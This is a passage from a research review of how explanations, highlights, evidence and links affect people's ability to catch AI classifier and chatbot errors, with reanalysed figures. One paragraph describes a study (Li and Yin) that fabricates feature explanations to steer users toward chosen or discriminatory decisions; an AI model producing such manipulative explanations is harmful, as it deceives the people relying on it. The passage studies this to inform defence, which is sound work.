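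The researchers offer two reasons why people with correspondence explanations rejected more labels. The first is that ranking by patches selects more varied examples than ranking by whole pictures, and varied examples contain more evidence against a wrong label. A phoebe mislabelled "olive-sided flycatcher" fooled all four people who saw *k*-NN examples and none of the three who saw CHM-Corr. But variety can explain only a small part of the gain, because the group with hidden boxes also saw the more varied examples and caught only about 39% of errors.

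They also suggest that boxes on branches or sky make people doubt the classifier. This explanation fits the figures better, since a box in the background looks just as odd when the label is correct. People also tended to reject correct labels when the input image didn't show a distinguishing feature, such as the stripes on one field sparrow's belly.

Closely similar species remained a problem. The five mix-ups that fooled most people were the same with and without the boxes. Participants accepted "loggerhead shrike" for a great grey shrike 20 times with the boxes and 19 times without. They accepted "western gull" for a California gull 15 times with either display. As with ordinary nearest-neighbour explanations, all the examples came from the predicted species. The PCNN display of Nguyen, Chen and colleagues includes examples from other species, but it shows whole pictures rather than matching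 patches.

### The experiment on everyday objects

People without an explanation were the most accurate on ImageNet, at 81.56%. People with EMD-Corr averaged 78.87%, those with CHM-Corr 77.23% and those with *k*-NN examples 75.76%. Hiding the boxes made no significant difference for EMD-Corr or CHM-Corr.

Most participants can recognise everyday objects unaided, so examples may do more to persuade them of a wrong label than to inform them. When classifiers labelled a tow truck "cab", everyone who saw only the label rejected it, but three of the six people who saw EMD-Corr's examples, with or without boxes, accepted it.

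The group without an explanation did better mainly because it rejected more labels. By the same calculation as for birds, it rejected about 71% of wrong labels and 8% of correct ones, while the group with CHM-Corr rejected about 60% and 5%. Sensitivity was similar, at about 2.0 without an explanation and 1.9 with CHM-Corr. The two groups again saw different pictures and different kinds of confidence score. ResNet-50's score is a probability from the network, while CHM-Corr's is a share of 20 votes.

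### Testing the claim of complementary performance

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also report complementary performance, which they describe as a first for these image tasks. They accept the classifier's label automatically when its confidence reaches a threshold, and have a person accept or reject the label when confidence is lower. The AI-only baseline uses the same kind of threshold but rejects every label with confidence below it. In the table, accuracy is the share of labels that each arrangement correctly accepts or rejects.

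| Classifier | ImageNet: AI alone | ImageNet: with people | Birds: AI alone | Birds: with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 86.11% | 88.63% | 87.38% | 87.45% |
| *k*-NN | 85.95% | 87.24% | 87.40% | 86.66% |
| EMD-Corr | 85.91% | 88.02% | 86.88% | 86.86% |
| CHM-Corr | 85.36% | 87.89% | 85.48% | 86.25% |

On ImageNet, adding people improved accuracy for every classifier, but the gain was as large for ResNet-50 without an explanation as for CHM-Corr (about 2.5 points). The team of people and ResNet-50 was also the most accurate on both datasets. The complementary performance therefore came from giving people the doubtful cases, and the boxes had no visible effect on it.

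On birds, people raised CHM-Corr's accuracy by 0.77 points, but together they were still less accurate than ResNet-50 alone. Averaged over the four classifiers, the gain on birds was 0.02 points.

Nobody worked in such a team during the experiment. The researchers calculated the results from people's decisions on labels at every level of confidence. Half of those labels were wrong, far more than in ordinary use, and the share was even higher among the doubtful cases. For ResNet-50 on birds, 298 of the 329 decisions below the threshold (91%) concerned wrong labels, while only about 61% of the labels below that threshold are wrong in the full test set. The calculation therefore gives too little weight to how often people reject correct labels.

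Correcting the weights is unlikely to reverse the result for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. People would still do better than the AI alone unless they had rejected nearly nine in ten of the doubtful labels that were correct. On birds, the reported gain for ResNet-50 is so small that the correction could turn it into a loss or make it larger, depending on how many of the 31 correct labels people accepted.

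### Letting people choose the patches

An obvious remedy for boxes that fall on the background is to let people move them. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) built CHM-Corr++, an interface for this, in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always ...*. The user selects patches on the 7 × 7 grid, and the classifier outputs a new label and new examples based on those patches. The user can repeat this before accepting or rejecting the original label.

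In one case, CHM-Corr relied on patches of a cardinal's body and labelled the bird "summer tanager". When the user included the beak, the label changed to "cardinal".

Eighteen people, most of them graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about bird pictures. About half of the labels were wrong. In some sessions they saw ordinary CHM-Corr explanations, and in others they could choose the patches, and did so about twice per picture.

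| Measure | Fixed patches | Patches chosen by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 60.13% | 59.39% |
| Correct labels accepted | 85.21% | 86.79% |

The difference in accuracy was not significant (*p* = 0.749), and people caught no more errors when they could choose the patches. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Based on the spread of the scores, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about five points to a gain of about six. This range is probably too narrow, because the statistical test treated 70 sessions as independent although they came from 18 people.

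People's decisions depended on whether the label changed when they chose new patches:

| Original label | After the user chose patches | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Label stayed the same | 90.80% |
| Correct | Label changed to a wrong one | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Label stayed the same | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Label changed to another wrong one | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Label changed to the correct one | 65.43% |

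People evidently took a stable label as a sign that it was correct and a changed label as a sign that it was wrong. This is reasonable up to a point, since the averages imply that roughly a quarter of correct labels changed, compared with more than half of wrong ones. But wrong labels that did not change became more convincing, and people caught barely half of them.

Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues suggest that the birds were already clear and centred, so people could seldom improve on the patches CHM-Corr had chosen. Choosing patches also cannot help when the right species is missing from the shortlist of 50. In one session, the label for a chipping sparrow changed from Baird's sparrow to clay-colored, then vesper, then savannah sparrow, and was never correct.

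### Naming the features to compare

Boxes show people where to look, but a beginner may still not know which difference matters there. Other explanations that use image parts have the same weakness. *EPIC* (2025) describes a method that explains a label with prototypical parts of images. In a user study, people agreed with 63.7% of the correct predictions on ImageNet and 61.1% on birds, both better than guessing, but they struggled to identify the wrong ones.

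A concept bottleneck model gives more guidance, because it lists the features it has detected and calculates the label from them alone. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested one that distinguishes two species of sparrow by six features, such as a striped chest and a white throat. If the model fails to detect a bird's striped chest, the user can see the mistake, switch the feature on and watch the label change.

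The 342 participants each judged ten birds, two of which the model had mislabelled. That error rate is much closer to ordinary use than a test with half of the labels wrong. People without AI help were right 73% of the time, and people who saw only the model's label were right 79% of the time. Those who also saw the features averaged 82%, or 83% if they could edit them. Both groups that saw features did significantly better than people without AI help, but neither did significantly better than people who saw only the label.

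The gains came from birds that the model had labelled correctly. On the mislabelled birds, the groups did not differ significantly. By a rough calculation from the averages, people working alone were right on about 70% of the mislabelled birds, and people who could edit the features were right on about 60%, so the wrong label may still have misled some of the people who could edit.

People used the editing function sensibly, changing 33% of the features that the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. But 30 of the 86 people in this group never changed anything. Without them, the group's overall accuracy was 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone (*p* = 0.049), and its accuracy on the mislabelled birds was 65%. The people who edited features may simply have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because leaving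 out the inactive participants made no comparable difference in a second study, on fraudulent emails.

In the email study, which had 363 participants, a list of features that people could read but not edit, such as time pressure and a request to reply, did help them catch the model's errors. With the list, people were right on 68% of the emails that the model had misclassified, compared with 55% with only the model's label (*p* = 0.047). Overall accuracy was not significantly different (83% with the list and 81% with only the label).

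## Choosing highlights that the user considers relevant

LIME highlights whichever words affected the model's output, including words such as "this" and "to" that no reader would use to judge a review. A selective explanation keeps the highlights that the user would consider relevant to the task and mutes the rest, so people have fewer, more meaningful words to compare with the prediction.

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, took the idea of showing only the highlights the user considers relevant from research on how people explain things to each other. A fatal car accident may have dozens of causes, but someone explaining it mentions only the few that matter to the listener, such as the driver being drunk. When the researchers filtered highlights in film reviews this way, over-reliance fell from 44.4% to 31.5% with one set of reviews and did not detectably change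 with another.

### How the filter works

The system has to predict which words a person would consider relevant in reviews that the person hasn't seen yet. It does this as follows:

1. The person reads ten sample reviews and indicates which words matter for judging them. An algorithm picks samples whose important words also occur in many other reviews, so that a few judgments cover a lot of vocabulary.
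2. A program uses these judgments to train a belief prediction model, which estimates whether the person would consider any other word relevant.
3. For each new review, LIME finds the ten words that contributed most to the classifier's label. Blue words support "positive" and red words support "negative".
4. The belief prediction model evaluates each of the ten. The display keeps the colour of the relevant words and turns the others grey.

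Lai and colleagues collected the judgments in two ways. For open-ended input, people wrote down the words they considered important. For critique-based input, they saw LIME's highlights and agreed or disagreed with each one.

The belief prediction model is a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability. Its input is the word's GloVe embedding, a list of 100 numbers that is similar for words people use in similar contexts. For a word *w* with embedding *v*, the estimated probability that the person considers it relevant is

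*p*(*w*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + *θ* · *v*))).

Training sets the 100 weights in *θ* and the constant *b*. It uses the words that the person marked as relevant as positive examples and an equal number of randomly chosen unmarked words as negative examples. The researchers did not use words that people had explicitly rejected, because people often rejected words only because their sentiment opposed the review's overall sentiment.

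One review from the study praises characters "superbly portrayed by Rachael Stirling and Kelley Hawes", and the highlights include "superbly" and "Hawes". Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and training gave *θ* = (3, 1) and *b* = −2. If the embedding of "superbly" is (0.9, 0.4), its weighted sum is 2.7 + 0.4 − 2 = 1.1, and the probability is 0.75. If the embedding of "Hawes" is (0.1, 0.2), the sum is −1.5 and the probability is 0.18. With a cut-off of 0.5, "superbly" stays blue and "Hawes" turns grey. The person need not have judged either word before, as long as they marked words like "excellent", whose embeddings resemble that of "superbly".

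The model gives each word the same probability wherever it occurs, although context can change a word's meaning. After critique-based input, the words it muted most often included "this", "movie" and "cast", but also "no", "not" and "bad". A reader who skips a greyed-out "not" may misread the sentence.

### Testing the filter on film reviews

The researchers trained the classifier, a version of the language model BERT, on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes. It labelled 85.2% of test reviews correctly. Each participant judged 20 reviews with the help of highlights and the classifier's label, which was wrong for half of the reviews. The control groups saw the same kind of display with all of LIME's highlights in colour.

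In Study 1, 118 people judged the same 20 reviews. One group gave open-ended input beforehand, another gave critique-based input, and the control group gave none. Each person who gave input then saw highlights filtered by a model of their own judgments.

In Study 2, none of the 161 participants gave input. The researchers trained one filter for everyone on a majority vote of the critique-based judgments from Study 1. Two groups, one with the filter and one without, judged the 20 reviews from Study 1. Two more groups judged reviews drawn at random, again with half of the labels wrong.

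The table compares filtered with unfiltered highlights.

| Measure | Own input, fixed reviews | Panel's input, fixed reviews | Panel's input, random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No significant difference (*p* = 0.09) | No significant difference | 74.6% → 81.8% (*p* < 0.05) |
| Over-reliance | No significant difference (*p* = 0.06) | No significant difference | 44.4% → 31.5% (*p* < 0.05) |
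| Time on the task | Slightly shorter, not significant (*p* = 0.06) | No significant difference | No difference (*p* = 0.76) |
| Workload | Higher (*p* < 0.05) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Perceived usefulness of the AI | Higher (*p* < 0.05) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Perceived understanding of the AI | Higher (*p* < 0.05) | Higher (*p* < 0.05) | Higher |

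Only the participants in Study 1 gave input, so comparing the two studies helps to separate the effect of giving input from that of seeing filtered highlights. People found the AI more useful and reported more workload only when they had given input themselves. The workload rose mainly because the task felt more mentally demanding. Lai and colleagues therefore attribute both effects to the input phase. They attribute the higher perceived understanding to the filtered highlights, since it also rose among people who had given no input. A cleaner test would add a group that gives input and then sees unfiltered highlights.

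These ratings don't measure whether people caught more errors. On the fixed reviews in Study 1, people who had given open-ended input rated the AI as more useful than the control group did. Yet they had the lowest accuracy and the highest over-reliance of the three groups, although these differences were not significant.

### Better judgement on the random reviews

Lai and colleagues do not report the false-rejection rate on the random reviews, but it can be calculated from over-reliance and the share of all labels that participants accepted. They accepted 69.0% of labels with unfiltered highlights and 63.3% with filtered ones.

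| Highlights | Error detection | False rejection | *d′* | *c* | Accuracy, 14.8% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 55.6% | 6.4% | 1.7 | 0.69 | 88% |
| Filtered | 68.5% | 4.9% | 2.1 | 0.59 | 91% |

People with filtered highlights rejected more wrong labels and slightly fewer correct ones. Sensitivity (*d′*) rose and the criterion (*c*) changed little, so general suspicion does not explain the gain. The boxes of CHM-Corr had the opposite effect. The last column uses the classifier's own error rate, and the filter still gives better results there because it did not make people reject more correct labels.

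However, the study had no group that saw only the label or worked without the AI. It shows that filtered highlights are better than unfiltered ones, but not that they are better than none. Bansal and colleagues found that highlights made people less accurate on some of the AI's mistakes, so the filter may only have removed part of that harm. The estimate of 91% is higher than the classifier's own 85.2%, but this does not establish complementary performance, because people may judge film reviews just as well without the AI.

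The 20 fixed reviews are another reason for caution. Participants made most of their mistakes on two of them. In Study 1, the filters reduced mistakes on those two but increased them on others. Lai and colleagues conclude that the fixed sample was unrepresentative, and random reviews do better show how the filter works in general. But they reached this explanation after seeing the results, and only one comparison, with about 40 people per group, supports the gain. Confirming the gain would require another experiment with random reviews.

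The way people give input also seems to matter. In Study 1, people who critiqued highlights marked an average of 51.9 different words as relevant, while people who wrote down their own listed only 11.1. The open-ended group's ten most common words were all positive, such as "masterpiece" and "amazing", so their filters had little input relevant to negative reviews. These filters also often muted "best" and "like". Designers of such filters should probably ask people to critique existing highlights. Pooling a panel's answers also spares each user the work.

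### Why filtering might expose a wrong label

Lai and colleagues' proposed explanation is that many of the words behind a wrong label are irrelevant. Muting them removes much of the label's apparent support, so the words that point to the right answer stand out more.

One review in Study 1 praised a singer's performance, but the classifier labelled it "negative". A participant who had given open-ended input still saw words such as "this" and "to" highlighted as negative, while the filter turned those words grey for a participant who had critiqued highlights. People in the open-ended group made more mistakes on this review.

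The filter raised the share of highlighted words that supported the true sentiment from 35.9% to 43.5% on random reviews with a wrong label, and from 77.7% to 79.2% on reviews with a correct label.

Filtering widened the gap in support between correct and wrong labels. Without the filter, 77.7% of the coloured words supported the label when it was correct and 64.1% when it was wrong, a gap of 13.6 percentage points. With the filter, the shares were 79.2% and 56.5%, a gap of 22.7 points. More than half of the coloured words still supported the label when it was wrong, but someone who judges a label by the share of highlights that agree with it would make fewer mistakes. A program could also count the colours and send reviews with mixed highlights to a second reader.

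This explanation fits the results on the fixed reviews less well. On the wrongly labelled ones, the filter again raised the share of coloured words that supported the true sentiment, but people caught no more errors. A better balance of colours is evidently not enough by itself, and Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the review's content may matter more.

The filter also cannot expose an error when the model relied on relevant words. Any reader would call "gorgeous" and "charming" relevant to the sentiment of the invented film review, so the filter would keep both highlights even though the label is wrong. If it muted a few meaningless words around them, the wrong label would look even better supported.

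### When muting a word hides a fault

Muting a highlight can also hide a bad reason that the model used. Most people would say that snow is irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf or a husky, so a filter trained on their judgments would mute the snow. But the snow helped students see what was wrong with the wolf classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues.

How much this matters depends on what the person has to decide. Someone deciding whether to accept the label on one photograph loses little, since the snow did not reveal which labels were wrong, but someone deciding whether to use the classifier at all loses the most important information. The same is true of an auditor looking for discrimination. If a lending model relies on postcodes, which can stand in for race, a filter based on what loan officers consider relevant might mute the postcode.

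Lai and colleagues turned irrelevant words grey instead of hiding them, so that people could still see that the classifier had used them. They also suggest keeping the original highlights and adding a second mark to the relevant ones. To expose a model's faults, they propose reversing the filter to emphasise features a person would find abnormal. Users could also do the filtering themselves. Participants in *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) felt that this helped them focus on what was relevant in explanations of image classifiers, but this finding is about their impressions, not whether they caught more errors.

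A filter based on intuition can also mute good evidence. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) examined words that help to predict sentiment although they do not seem to. Without help, participants correctly judged which sentiment such a word indicated only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. If a correct prediction rests on such words, muting them makes it look unsupported, and people may reject it. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, however, false rejections fell slightly. The risk is probably greater in fields where the model has learned patterns that its users don't know.

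Changing an attribution to suit its reader can go much further than muting words. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) trained a neural network to predict how people would decide after seeing a case, the AI's prediction and a set of feature scores. A program then started from random scores and adjusted them until the network predicted that people would make the decision the researchers wanted. The only constraint was that the scores had to favour the AI's prediction overall. The program had no access to the AI model, so the scores contained no information about how the AI reached its prediction.

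Li and Yin tested these invented explanations on four tasks: predicting income, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, detecting biased text, and detecting toxic text. When the explanations were meant to steer people toward the decisions that a statistical combination of human and AI judgments recommended, people were significantly more accurate than with real attributions on every task except detecting toxic text. When the explanations were meant to steer people toward discriminatory decisions, people's decisions became significantly less fair on the same three tasks. In both cases, people rated the invented explanations about as highly as real ones.

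An increase in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is true, and users are unlikely to notice if it isn't. A company that filters or adjusts attributions should let an independent reviewer compare them with the original scores, especially when the company gains from people accepting the AI's advice.

### Choosing the kind of explanation for each person

Personalisation can also mean changing which kind of explanation a person sees. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, tested this with Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players hear or read a question word by word and interrupt when they think they know the answer. An AI continually displayed its best guess. Beside it, the player could see any of these aids:

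- the AI's five most probable answers, with its confidence in each;
- the four most similar questions from the training data;
- highlights on important words of the question, and on the same words in the similar questions;
- the "autopilot", a signal that recommends answering now or waiting.

Highlights on the similar questions make sense only when those questions and the highlights on the main question are visible, which left 20 possible combinations. A bandit algorithm chose one combination for each question. Bandit algorithms learn by trial and error, and must balance repeating what has worked against trying something else.

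The reward was a score called expected wins, which estimates how likely an answer is to beat an opponent. A correct answer halfway through the question earned 0.3 points and one at the very end only 0.05. The algorithm, LinUCB, describes each option by a list of numbers *x*, which here covers the question, the AI's confidence, the player's record so far and the highlights. In its standard form, it picks the option with the highest value of

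*θ* · *x* + *α* √(*x*ᵀ *A*⁻¹ *x*).

The first term is the reward expected from past results. The second is a bonus that is larger for options unlike those the algorithm has already tried, because the matrix *A* summarises the earlier choices. The constant *α* sets how much the algorithm explores.

Twenty crowd workers each played 60 questions alone, and 20 experienced players competed against each other on 144 questions. Some players saw the aids the bandit chose. Others saw every aid, only the autopilot, or a random combination for each question. Some of the crowd workers saw only the AI's guess. For comparison, the researchers calculated the score of the AI playing alone with the autopilot.

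In both experiments, players who saw the aids chosen by the bandit had the highest average score of any group with human players. The experts in this group also scored higher than the AI alone. The crowd workers scored about the same as the AI, and only slightly higher than crowd workers who saw every aid.

These results are weak evidence about catching errors. Expected wins depend on speed as well as accuracy, and Feng and Boyd-Graber did not measure how often players rejected wrong guesses. The twenty people were also divided among four or five conditions, leaving only four or five people in each, so a few strong players could account for the differences. It is also unclear whether adapting to individuals produced the gain. After about 60 questions, the bandit ranked highlights on the question first, then similar questions, then the list of alternatives. An earlier study had found the same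 order for players in general, so showing everyone the same top-ranked aids might have worked as well.

*Modiste*, a tool described in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2023), uses the same kind of algorithm to learn which form of support leads each person to the fewest errors. This works best if people respond to the same support consistently over time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that a person's rate of over-reliance stayed stable throughout a study. Personality questionnaires hardly predicted this rate, so a system would have to learn it from the person's decisions.

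Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, object that people's reliance changes as they see the AI succeed and fail. Their experiments come closest to testing whether personalised explanations help people catch errors. Lay participants answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses. In each of 30 cases, participants first decided alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice and confidence before making a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

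Trust strongly affected what people did when they disagreed with the AI. Doctors switched to a wrong diagnosis 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore changed the explanation according to the person's last trust rating. If the rating was above 8, the person saw a counter-explanation, a short text in which the language model GPT-4o gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. Compared with no explanation, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10–23%. The sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates fell by 19–36%, which suggests that people did not merely reject more advice. Supporting explanations for people whose trust was below 5 reduced under-reliance by 13–31%.

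Showing counter-explanations all the time helped less. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none, perhaps because they stopped reading the explanations closely.

The adaptive design needs a trust rating after every case, because the researchers could not predict trust accurately enough from behaviour alone. Participants also learned the right answer after each case, which seldom happens so quickly at work. Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down, because a ten-second pause without any explanation also reduced over-reliance at high trust. A pause is much easier to build, so personalised counter-explanations should be tested against it.

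## Showing evidence and sources for an answer

When a search engine answers a question such as who played the Joker in *The Lego Batman Movie*, it can also show a sentence from an encyclopaedia that names the actor. This sentence is evidence, meaning a passage, quotation or link that people can use to check the answer. A language model can also write its own argument for an answer, but the argument comes from the same system as the answer and may contain the same mistake.

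One sentence from a trusted source can settle a factual question, such as where Einstein was born, but no single highlighted sentence can settle whether a whole film review is positive. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) suggests that evidence also helps more than highlights on a review because a retrieved passage gives the reader new information, whereas highlights mark words the reader can already see.

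### What the check assumes

A passage settles a question only if all of the following are true:

- People have good reason to trust the source.
- The quotation really occurs in the source. A program that copies passages from stored documents guarantees this, but a language model that writes out a quotation may alter or invent it.
- The passage answers the question that the person asked.

A designer can guard against unreliable sources and misquotations by searching only vetted documents and having software check every quotation against them. The person usually still has to judge whether the passage answers the question, and people often misjudge it. In the experiment by González and colleagues, a system answered that baseball's National League has 30 teams, and quoted a Wikipedia sentence about the 30 teams of the National League and American League, 15 in each. The quotation was real and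 contained the right answer, 15, but many participants accepted 30.

Some questions need evidence from more than one passage. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked people to judge the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. The passages they saw mentioned some tours but gave no total. One participant found only a couple of tours in them and still judged the claim true.

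### Passages quoted beside an answer

In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) ran an early test of evidence using Quizbowl, a trivia game in which they later tested personalised aids. They gave players a search program as a teammate. The program compared the question with Wikipedia pages and old quiz questions, then guessed the answer attached to the best match. Players could see the ten best guesses with their scores, extracts from the matching texts, and highlights on the words that the question and the extracts shared.

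One question described a river whose navigable portion begins at Kisangani. The program guessed "Congo River" and showed an extract about a river that is navigable downstream from Kisangani. A player who did not know the answer could see that the extract matched this clue in the question.

Experienced players knew enough to overrule the program when it was wrong. Novices answered more aggressively with its help but were worse than experienced players at telling useful help from misleading help. An extract can match one clue in a question but not the others, and a novice may not notice the mismatch.

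González and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong answers. A model found answers in Wikipedia to questions that people had typed into Google. Seven groups of 75 crowd workers each judged answers to 40 questions, half of which the model had got wrong. Workers gained 15 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for rejecting an answer.

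Five groups heard the answers, as they would from a voice assistant, and two read them on a screen. One spoken group got only the answer, and another also got the model's confidence, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often the model was right. Every group with evidence also got the confidence and the title of the Wikipedia article.

The table shows the groups for which González and colleagues report the share of wrong answers accepted. The false-rejection rates and the sensitivity, *d′*, are calculated from their figures.

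| Display | Accuracy | Error detection | False rejection | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, spoken | 68.1% | 60% | 24% | 1.0 |
| Confidence and one sentence, spoken | 75.6% | 66% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Confidence and one sentence, on screen | 74.7% | 68% | 19% | 1.4 |
| Confidence and a paragraph, on screen | 77.6% | 70% | 15% | 1.6 |

People who heard an evidence sentence rejected more wrong answers and fewer correct ones than people who heard only the answer and the model's confidence. If the sentence had just made people more suspicious, they would have rejected more correct answers too, so it helped them tell wrong answers from correct ones. The gain on wrong answers was modest but significant. It is less certain how much evidence helps people who read answers on a screen, because no group read the answer and confidence without a passage.

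More evidence was not always better. The spoken sentence lasted about 15 seconds and the spoken paragraph 30 to 40 seconds. People who heard the paragraph were right 70.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than with the confidence alone, and nearly 65% of them found it too long. On a screen, over 85% thought the same paragraph was the right length. Summaries that packed information from the paragraph into one sentence did not help significantly either, perhaps because listeners could not take in so much at once.

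González and colleagues removed questions that the model had answered correctly but with a passage that did not justify the answer, which made the evidence look more helpful. In ordinary use, people would probably reject some of these correct answers, so the false-rejection rate would be higher than in the table.

Fok and Weld count this study among the five in which explanations led to complementary performance. That standard was easy to meet here, because accepting every answer would have been right only 50% of the time. At the rates measured for the on-screen paragraph, people would be more accurate than if they accepted every answer only when more than about 17% of the answers were wrong.

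### Passages compared with the model's own explanation

Reading passages takes time, but a language model can turn them into a short explanation. To compare passages with explanations, Si and colleagues had 80 crowd workers, in five groups of 16, each judge 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a collection whose writers had used Wikipedia to compose statements meant to fool other people. A search program found ten relevant paragraphs for each claim, and GPT-3.5 used them to judge whether the claim was true and explain why. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

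People who saw GPT-3.5's explanation were right 74% of the time and took about a minute per claim. People who read the passages were right 73% of the time but took two and a half minutes. Those who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. The groups differed much more when Si and colleagues split the claims by whether GPT-3.5's explanation reached the right verdict.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where the explanation was wrong |
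|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| The explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The explanation and ten passages | 87% | 43% |
| One argument for the claim and one against it | 73% | 56% |

People who saw a wrong explanation were less accurate than chance. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject.

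People who saw only the passages avoided this harm, but they judged only 54% of these claims correctly, barely better than chance. Missing evidence was part of the reason. For 18.5% of all claims, the ten paragraphs lacked at least one sentence needed to check them, and GPT-3.5 was wrong on 32% of those claims, compared with 20% of the rest. But these figures imply that the evidence was complete for nearly three-quarters of the claims it got wrong. Even with complete evidence, readers had to find the decisive sentences in almost 1,900 words, and claims that misled GPT-3.5 were probably harder for people too.

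Adding passages to the explanation did not reliably undo the effect of a wrong verdict. People given both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the passages, but they were right on only 43% of the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong. With 16 people per group, the gap between 43% and 54% could be due to chance. Google DeepMind has tested an assistant that shows evidence without a verdict, which avoids the risk of misleading people with a wrong one.

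Whether to show people passages or an explanation depends on how often the model is wrong. If people behaved as they did here, they would judge more accurately with passages alone than with the explanation alone only if more than about 30% of the model's verdicts were wrong. With a more accurate model, people would judge more accurately on average with the explanation, and in less than half the time, but they would also accept more of the wrong verdicts.

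Some people did notice that an explanation was wrong, most often because it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as a cemetery in the Bronx. One participant wrote that the explanation sounded as if it agreed with the claim.

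### Links that people have to open

Chatbots often list links below an answer instead of quoting the passages. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested links and explanations separately and together. Each of the 308 participants used a fictitious AI system called "Theta" to help answer eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In a pilot study, fewer than half of the participants had answered any given question correctly without help.

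The experiment varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with three links. Each participant saw one of each of the eight resulting kinds of response, in random order and with random questions. ChatGPT had written one explanation for the correct answer to each question and another for the incorrect answer. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine. All of them worked, and the pages were relevant and mostly accurate. Participants could open the links but were not allowed to search elsewhere.

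The rates below come from the averages that Kim and colleagues report. The last column shows what accuracy would be if 10% of Theta's answers were wrong instead of half.

| Theta's response | Error detection | False rejection | *d′* | *c* | Accuracy, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 | 63% |
| Answer and explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 | 72% |
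| Answer and links | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 | 69% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 | 74% |

A negative *d′* means people rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions on which intuition misleads most people.

Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept any answer. Links helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones, so they accepted more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones. The effect of links on agreement with Theta differed significantly between correct and wrong answers (*p* = 0.002). People's overall tendency to accept answers, measured by the criterion *c*, barely changed, so general suspicion does not explain the gain. But people with links and no explanation still accepted 68% of the wrong answers.

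When links came with an explanation, people caught fewer errors than with links alone (23.1% compared with 31.8%), but they also rejected fewer correct answers. Links alone give higher overall accuracy only if more than about 43% of answers are wrong. Adding an explanation to the links of a fairly accurate system would therefore raise average accuracy, even though people would miss more of the system's mistakes. If the system were right 90% of the time, people in all four conditions would be less accurate than if they accepted every answer.

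Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one in all four tasks that offered them. People opened links slightly less often when there was an explanation, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.086). They were no more likely to open a link when the answer was wrong than when it was correct.

When an answer was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. This comparison may overstate the benefit of opening links, because people who do so may be more careful anyway. Participants opened a link in 154 of the 616 cases where a wrong answer came with links, so they both opened a link and rejected the answer in only about 9% of these cases. Persuading everyone to open a link would not have been enough, since nearly two-thirds of those who did still accepted the wrong answer.

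The links led to whole web pages, so people had to find the relevant sentence themselves. Participants in the study by González and colleagues saw the sentence on screen and rejected about two-thirds of wrong answers. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that quoting the passage is better than linking to it.

Before the larger experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions. These participants opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the larger experiment, perhaps because they were having a live conversation or because a researcher was watching. When they checked sources for a wrong answer, they reached the right answer seven times and accepted ChatGPT's answer four times. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled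 from square to square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and a participant discovered the mistake by checking a source.

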